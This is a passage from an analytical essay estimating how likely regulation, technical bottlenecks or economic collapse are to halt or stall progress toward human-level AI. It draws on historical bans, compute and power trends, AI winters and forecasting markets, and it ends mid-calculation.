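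Most of Grace's examples are slowdowns rather than halts, and many are local. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same problem in their companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that American states license even hairdressers, but licensing hasn't stopped people from getting haircuts.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked for cases of outright restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He reports that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The abandoned nuclear programmes are good evidence that states can give up a powerful weapon, but poor evidence that doing so halts a technology's progress, because the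 countries that kept their programmes went on improving the bomb.

Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, draw the opposite conclusion from history in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accept that governments can constrain a technology such as nuclear power, which has cheap substitutes, but argue that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Their examples include nuclear weapons and strong encryption. US export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but programmers spread it over the internet anyway, as Scher and colleagues note. On human cloning, Barnett and colleagues answer that one generation is too short a time to tell.

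Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company that wants to keep people in work, argues in *Technocalvinism* that this theory can't be tested. Its supporters can dismiss any counterexample as not decisive, whether it is a technology people could have built but didn't, or one they built unusually early, as in the Apollo programme. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim that all decisive technologies arrive. The narrower claim about substitutes can be tested, and the reversals in Italy and Belgium support it, because both countries changed their policies when the alternatives got worse.

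Human workers and today's AI models are substitutes of a kind for human-level AI, and a country that banned further development could keep using both. The country would therefore lose little at first, but its losses would grow quickly if a rival built systems that did the same work for much less money or gave the rival a military advantage.

Grace's best reply is that if governments believed superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, they would have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. The cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* don't test this directly, because the project looks for technologies that people gave up because of harm to others, whereas a loss of control over AI would also harm the people who built it. But human-level AI would be profitable long before building it was obviously suicidal, so this argument supports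 a ban on superintelligence more than a ban on AI that only matches people.

Maas is cautious about applying his cases to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought in 2022 that AI largely lacked these features. Public dislike has since grown, as the 2026 polls show, but AI now earns far more money. Korzekwa adds that the lessons of nuclear power apply better if advanced AI needs large, easily tracked facilities, which so far it does. However, inspectors may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. And if a single system could endanger the world, a ban with as many gaps as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

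### The selection problem

Estimating how often bans work requires a list of attempts that includes the failures, and no such list exists. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for examples of restraint, so its list is evidence that restraint happens but not of how often. Maas has collected about 160 candidates in a similar way, and says that many need much more analysis. Some may be ordinary commercial failures. For example, he suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further.

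Maas argues that there is also a bias toward underestimating restraint, because people remember the arms races that followed failed agreements, while a weapon that officials considered and rejected may be recorded only in an archive. Later observers may also assume that a cancelled project could never have worked, even though the people who cancelled it thought it could.

Neither bias has a known size, so we can't subtract one from the other. A better method would be to start from a list of technologies that researchers compiled for an unrelated reason, then check which ones governments had tried to stop. The database used in the search for rebounds might work, because its 135 cost and production series were not chosen for their history of regulation. It would still miss technologies that never reached production.

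The durations of these bans are also uncertain. The bans on cloning, gene editing and biological weapons are still in force, so their current ages are only the minimum time they will last. The bans on nuclear power looked permanent for decades before parliaments began to repeal them.

### A rough base rate

When a national government seriously tries to restrict a technology, the restriction fairly often lasts. Six of the eight restrictions in the table lasted more than a decade in at least one large country or bloc. The other two were research pauses that their sponsors had always described as temporary.

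Worldwide success is rarer. Human cloning is the only clear case in the table, and heritable gene editing is a second if one overlooks He's experiment. Neither offered a quick profit or a military advantage. Nuclear power, GM crops, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, strong encryption and CFCs would be better comparisons for AI because some government or industry saw large and early gains in each, and of these, governments stopped only CFCs worldwide.

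The attempt to control nuclear weapons is perhaps the most relevant of the five failures. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs to an international authority once a system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this, including the argument that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. An immediate freeze on frontier AI could face the same objection, because it would leave American companies ahead.

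One success in six is too few to give a reliable rate. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the record:

(1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 25%

If CFCs are left out because AI has no comparable substitute, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. A slightly different set of cases could easily give 10% or 30%. Governments never attempted a worldwide ban on nuclear power or GM crops, so those failures are weak evidence about how well a treaty would work. They do suggest that restrictions in a few countries would not add up to a halt.

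A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a serious attempt by at least one major government to stop a technology this valuable has a 10–25% chance of stopping it worldwide for several years. The chance that governments halt AI must be lower, because they may never make a serious attempt.

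## Technical and economic stalls

Progress toward human-level AI could also stop even if no government forbids it, because the methods stop working or the money runs out. In June 2025, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argued that bottlenecks were likely to emerge by 2030, and that progress could slow seriously if AGI hadn't arrived by then. Progress has sped up since then, but 2030 is still some way off, and several of the bottlenecks could begin to limit progress at about the same time.

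### Chips

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though less quickly than it was. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That year was exceptional because ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

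According to Epoch AI, the industry could make enough processors in 2025 but was short of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Few companies can supply either, and a new plant takes years to build, so a shortage can hold back the whole industry for a while. But the shortage is of factory capacity, which high prices encourage manufacturers to expand.

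Training compute has grown fivefold a year, much faster than chip supply. Frontier developers managed this partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Developers can also devote more of their own chips to training, but Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this would sustain fivefold growth for only another one or two years.

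Neither share can exceed 100%. Once developers reach that limit, training compute can grow only as fast as supply. If the pace of AI progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute, a fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth would cut progress to about 57% of its present rate. Progress would slow severely, but AI would still improve every year.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates what newer hardware can do. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference matters for AI research because agents now do much of it.

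Chip supply would stop growing altogether only after a severe shock, such as a war that closed Taiwan's factories. Replacement factories would take four or five years to build, and until then developers would be limited to the chips they already owned. Such a war is one of the few events that could cause a technical halt by itself.

### Power and building times

AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York state, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that the largest already used as much power as a medium-sized city. Utilities can't connect loads of that size quickly, so some developers generate their own electricity. But by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had sold almost everything it could make through 2028.

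A power shortage would also cause a slowdown rather than a halt. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its compute quadrupled, so more efficient chips raised its compute per watt by about a third each year. A developer that couldn't get more power could still increase its compute by about a third a year if it kept replacing its old chips.

Building times may matter more than any single shortage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long developers must wait at different levels of investment.

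| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

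Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know whether it will earn a return. They prefer to fund a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next one. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the wait, so growth slows even if every step pays off. Epoch AI calculated that a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030 if past trends continued, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

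There is little sign of this slowdown so far. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 it estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Part of that money pays for projects that investors approved long ago, so the slowdown may still come. Determined companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

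In a separate report for Google DeepMind on the years to 2030, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome the limits on compute, power and data. Even a limit they can overcome may delay them by a year or two.

### Training data

Larger models need more text to learn from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers make the best use of additional compute by enlarging the model and its training text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so each should grow with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much text each year.

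Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing amounted to about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), including the gain from training on good text several times. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. A developer that started with that amount and used 2.2 times as much each year would run out around the end of 2027. The estimate of the stock is very uncertain, ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

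Synthetic data can't yet replace human writing in pre-training, according to Stanford's AI Index, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs much less human writing. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model produces its own training material, so developers need to supply only problems and a way to check the answers.

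This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much programming, and less well for advising a grieving client or managing a difficult colleague. A shortage of text might therefore leave AI improving rapidly at some tasks and hardly at all at others, which would delay human-level AI without stopping the growth of the most capable systems.

### Diminishing returns to scale

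Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers make it larger:

L = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a developer balances N and D well, ten times as much compute removes roughly 30% of the avoidable error. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left and costs ten times as much.

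Scaling has thus had diminishing returns from the start, and developers have offset them by increasing compute exponentially. The first sign of a stall would probably be a training run that nobody was willing to pay for. OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. The model was expensive to run and improved less than many users had hoped, and OpenAI removed it from its service for software developers within five months.

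By then reasoning models had given developers another way to turn compute into capability, but this method has its own limit. According to Epoch AI, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth of reinforcement learning compute for at most one or two years. Epoch AI thought the exceptional gains of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow as a result.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research, which found that the company's progress had accelerated. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Its headline estimate was that the pace had doubled, but this depends on the method. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and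 including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Even the lowest figure is a small acceleration, and a stall would have put it well below 1.

### Abilities that present methods may lack

Today's AI models mostly stop learning when their training ends. They can use information they are given during a task, but that doesn't change their parameters, and further training on new material can make them worse at what they could do before. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that its absence was a major obstacle to replacing office workers, because people are valuable largely for the context they build up over months.

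*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models on ten broad areas of human cognition. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored a little under 60% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories. Developers have since relied mainly on workarounds. An agent can keep written notes and read them before its next task, and a company can put recent lessons into the next model, which now arrives within months. Poor memory may partly explain why every model fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's test on real work, but the test didn't isolate the effect of memory.

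80,000 Hours cites François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning puzzles for AI, as arguing that the current approach has a fatal flaw and needs new ideas. If he's right, the missing idea could come next year, or the field could wait decades, as it did between the first neural networks of the 1950s and the ones that worked well in the 2010s. This kind of limit could keep AI below human level for a long time, more so than a shortage of chips or power, because spending more wouldn't remove it.

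### Research and mathematics in 2026

The evidence from inside AI companies does not suggest that such a limit has started to slow progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often its agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

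Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that staff criticised the agents' judgment about research and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

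In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had much more compute. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that might become more important as other bottlenecks diminished. Agents could therefore speed up research for a year or two and then run into limits on chips and power. In a November OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers currently value agents more than a substantial share of their compute.

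Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI is still becoming more capable. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November. The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Epoch AI also found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

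On 7 October, a day after releasing a large batch of results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Mathematicians can find such errors in days because a proof is either valid or not, and software can often check it. This also makes mathematics easy to train on, so the results show that the methods still work where answers can be checked. They are much weaker evidence about work where nobody can say for years whether a decision was right.

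### Whether the real world sets a speed limit

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan thinks AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers must wait for those cases to turn up, and people are reluctant to try a system that still makes expensive mistakes. He thinks the cost of errors explains why agents that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop. Self-driving cars are an example of the delay. Google began its project in 2009 but did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver until 2020.

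Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, replied that AI might not need to learn each job by doing it. Developers could train it on games, code and simulations, where failures do little harm and data is plentiful, and it might then learn messier work from a few examples. She also thought the timetable for automating every occupation mattered less than what happened first inside AI companies, which could apply AI almost entirely to further AI research. The rest of the world would see little of this until the system was very capable.

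Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count as evidence against the speed limit, as would an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if the agent were slow and expensive. He also said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were giving their systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money.

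AI companies have partly automated their own research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. At OpenAI, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of agents' output. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year.

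So far, Cotra looks right about AI research and Narayanan about much other work. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a third of the everyday tasks in ShellBench, and Naam's comparison of OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with benchmark forecasts supports the same conclusion. If Narayanan's speed limit holds, it would delay AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but it wouldn't halt progress, because each system companies deployed would provide more experience for the next one.

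### From disappointing revenue to fewer chips

AI progress could also stall if nobody would pay for the next step, even if the methods still worked. AI companies' revenue has so far grown very fast. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. Anthropic put its own at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by April 2026. In December 2026, however, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

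Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose compute bill grows fourfold a year needs either revenue that grows almost as fast or investors who expect it to.

Investors were willing to fund a frontier AI developer in November 2026. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. The sale was worth about two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same sum would cover slightly less than one year, so even a record share sale does not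 free a frontier developer from relying on investors for long.

Lenders are supplying a growing share of the money for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bond issuance by the largest cloud companies would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expected AI businesses to need still more money in 2027 and to raise it from more kinds of lender. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the largest cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, so it measures commitments rather than likely losses.

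The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips in its new data centres. Such deals make growth easier while demand is strong, but if one company gets into financial trouble, its suppliers and lenders can lose money at the same time.

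If revenue disappointed, lenders would demand higher interest. That alone might not change much, since one extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, which the hyperscalers could easily pay. The danger is greater for smaller data-centre operators with weaker credit, and for everyone if lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate. Borrowing could also become more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bank notes that war in the Middle East has raised energy prices and that government bond yields in several rich countries are near two-decade highs.

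Companies would then cancel projects, starting with those they hadn't begun. Cancellations are an unreliable signal, though. In early 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped several data-centre leases. Commentators took this as a sign that the boom was ending, but Microsoft then increased its spending. Chip orders would be a better indicator, since a company in difficulty can finish a building and leave it partly empty.

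Compute would stop growing only if chip sales fell very steeply. If annual sales have been rising 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the compute in existence. If sales then stayed at that level, the world's compute would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. If sales instead fell by 80%, compute would grow by only about 12% in the first year and 11% in the second, and worn-out chips could cancel most of that growth. An ordinary downturn would therefore slow progress, while a collapse as deep as the worst industrial busts could nearly halt it.

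Such a collapse depends partly on whether AI makes its customers more productive. On 9 November 2026 the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He ranked the data-centre boom among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money buys imports, or by about 0.6% counting the effect of the rising stock market. If he's right about productivity, customers' willingness to pay depends heavily on what they expect AI to do later, which can change in a week. His GDP figures also suggest that an end to construction would not by itself cause a deep recession, so governments might feel less pressure to rescue the industry.

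### What would survive a crash

A crash would bankrupt companies without destroying what they had built. Their chips would go to creditors, who would sell or rent them cheaply to the remaining companies and researchers. After the dot-com crash of 2000, bankrupt telecommunications companies left behind fibre-optic cable that later carried online video and cloud computing. Chips become outdated within about five years, while cable lasts for decades, but five years of cheap compute would still allow a good deal of research.

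Researchers would keep their skills, and many would move to the companies that survived. Some of those companies don't depend on lenders. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, generated about $125 billion in cash from its operations in 2024, mostly from advertising, and could keep funding a frontier laboratory even if every AI start-up failed. Its shareholders might object. When Meta's share price collapsed in 2022, after heavy spending on virtual reality, the company laid off 11,000 people, and its capital spending fell the following year. But Meta didn't give up research. A company with fewer rivals could also keep its lead for less money.

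Governments might also step in with funding. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and China launched a semiconductor fund worth about $48 billion in 2024. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion. These sums are small compared with private spending. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. State money could sustain frontier research after a crash, but probably not at its present speed unless a government came to see AI as essential to its security and spent accordingly.

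For these reasons, a crash is more likely to slow progress than to halt it. It also would not prevent another attempt, since investors could return without anyone's permission once prices had fallen far enough or someone had found a cheaper method.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. A government report helped to cause the collapse of the 1970s. Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of the field, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI, and published his survey in 1973. Lighthill thought that industrial automation and computer models of the brain were worthwhile, but that the work meant to connect them, particularly on general-purpose robots, had failed to deliver what its supporters promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must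 consider grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones.

British funding for AI shrank, and only a few universities kept substantial programmes. In the United States, Congress had already told the Defense Department to favour research with a direct military use. The department's research agency, DARPA, cut support for AI in the mid-1970s after disappointing results in speech recognition.

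Neither government banned AI research, and Lighthill did not propose a ban. Researchers with other funding could continue. During these years, researchers in Edinburgh helped develop the programming language Prolog, and a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. The British cuts were an economic stall in which the government acted as a disappointed investor, and they had a large effect because the field had few other funders. A similar report today would have little direct effect on frontier developers, who get most of their money from private investors and customers.

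The British AI winter lasted about ten years. It ended in 1983, when the government launched the £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious AI project.

By then companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They often ran them on costly computers designed for the AI programming language Lisp. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain and failed in odd ways on cases their rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and funding stayed low into the 1990s.

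Some of the most important work in the field continued through this second winter. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks, in 1986. Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and banks were using his systems to read cheques by the late 1990s.

Computers kept getting faster in that period because businesses and households were buying them for other purposes, so neural networks became more practical even while AI was out of fashion. Researchers might not have this advantage in a new winter, because a collapse in AI spending today would probably slow progress in chips too, as would a long ban.

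## Comparing the likelihood of the three causes

Forecasters rarely estimate the chance that governments will halt AI before it reaches human level, but they have published odds for related events, including treaties, blocked releases and AI winters. Together, these odds suggest that a regulatory halt is less likely than a stall. That ranking could change if AI keeps improving quickly and something frightens several governments into acting at once.

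### A forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions for AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones had held, and multiplied the ten probabilities to get 0.4%.

| Condition | Odds in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
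|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | Largely overtaken for cognitive work |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | Overtaken where software can check answers |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Overtaken for many tasks |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open, but human-level AI needs only cognitive skills |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | Partly overtaken |
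| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Open |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising one | 90% | Open |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Open |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Open |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | Open |

Events have removed most of the doubt about algorithms and learning, at least for cognitive work. With only months of training, models can now help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but they still can't learn on the job.

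The low odds on cost came from a guess that AI would need about as much computing as a human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, give or take a factor of 10,000. An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup>. By their central estimate, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could do the work of between one and 15 people. Today's models do hours of skilled programming with far less hardware than that, so the central estimate was much too high for this kind of work.

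Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave equal weight to seven possible power requirements, ranging from under one gigawatt to over 10,000. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, enough to meet the three lowest. But they had already expected industry to meet those three, so treating them as certain to be met raises the 46% only to about 48%.

The 2023 probabilities for the five technical conditions multiply to about 1%, so the five possible derailments hardly affected the overall estimate. If industry met every technical condition, the derailments would leave a 38% chance of success, and regulation and war would be the biggest risks, at 30% each. The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline.

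The 30% for regulation, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call a guess, covers any delay that pushes AI past 2043, even one of a few years, so it is not an estimate of a halt. They advise anyone who expects such AI within five or ten years to lower the derailment odds substantially. If the risk is the same every year, 30% over 20 years is about 1.8% a year, or 16% over ten years and 8.5% over five.

### What forecasters expect now

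The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) from April and May. The survey covered a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a higher standard than matching skilled people.

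The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, or about 2% a year.

The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts and superforecasters thought the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the survey closed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that all the forecasters it tracks who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier, after a year in which almost everyone had moved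 theirs later. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in July that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order against Fable 5, issued two days after the survey closed, does not count as such a restriction because the model was already on sale. Panellists who expected a restriction sooner pointed to the European Commission's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Those who expected one later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. If they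 are right, a ban on training is even less likely than a restriction on release.

Forecasts also cover stronger measures. In June 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, and a 40% chance of American restrictions on compute capacity before 2050. Metaculus users gave only a 5% chance of a US–China treaty limiting AGI, even though its deadline was a year later than the agreement's, presumably because a signed treaty is harder to achieve. Manifold's thinly traded play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23% in March.

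These forecasts have different deadlines, so it helps to convert them to yearly rates. If p is the chance of an event within n years and the risk is constant, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − p)/n.

| Event | Source | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation delays AI past 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 30% | 1.8% |
| US restricts compute capacity before 2050 | Metaculus | 40% | 2.2% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | 9% | 3.8% |
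| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | Metaculus | 5% | 1.5% |
| Enforced international moratorium by end of 2033 | Manifold | 23% | 3.4% |
| US, UK or EU restricts a release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute | 50% | 15% |

None of these events is a halt. An American compute restriction might be mild, and Manifold's criteria set no minimum length, so a moratorium that collapsed after a month would count. The AI Futures Project gives odds of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, but that deal would let AI reach human level before pausing. The yearly chance of a regulatory halt should therefore be lower than most of the rates in the table.

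Such odds can also change quickly. Metaculus users once gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a safety pause on all training above a certain size before 2026. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a 40% chance of a pause by Anthropic that month. Anthropic announced its six-week delay at the end of November.

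Only one of these forecasts compares the causes directly. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* put an AI winter at 33%, benign superintelligence at 27%, an effective international moratorium at 17% and other reasons at 23%. It is an unusual sample of opinion because its creator assumed that continued development would otherwise kill everyone, and few people traded in it. Its traders thought a winter, which could be technical or economic, was about twice as likely as a moratorium.

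### Illustration 1: competing yearly risks

Suppose that each year human-level AI has some chance of arriving and each cause has some chance of halting progress toward it, and that only the first of these events counts. If the rates stay constant, the chance that a given cause comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, including the rate for human-level AI.

If the annual rate is 0.15 for the arrival of human-level AI, 0.02 for a regulatory halt, and 0.03 each for technical and economic stalls, the rates sum to 0.23, and a regulatory halt comes first in about 9% of cases (0.02/0.23). These rates are illustrative, although 0.02 is close to several of the rates above.

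| Yearly arrival rate | Human-level AI first | Regulatory halt first | Technical stall first | Economic stall first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 65% | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.30 | 79% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

An arrival rate of 0.02 roughly matches the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. At 0.30 the median wait, ignoring halts, is a little over two years, which is close to Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of AI research. Two people who agree on how likely governments are to act in any given year can therefore still differ by a factor of four on how likely a regulatory halt is. Much of the disagreement about whether regulation will stop AI may come from disagreement about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

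The speed of progress doesn't affect the ranking in this calculation, because regulation always causes a quarter of the halts. That follows from holding the rate of regulation fixed, which is unrealistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the odds of regulation to rise greatly as AGI came closer.

### Illustration 2: the steps to a lasting halt

The other way to estimate the chance of a regulatory halt is to multiply the steps it requires. Suppose the chance that a major government enacts a serious restriction before human-level AI arrives is 0.3, that the restriction reaches training as well as sales is 0.4, that rival countries join is 0.3, and that the arrangement lasts for several years is 0.5. Then

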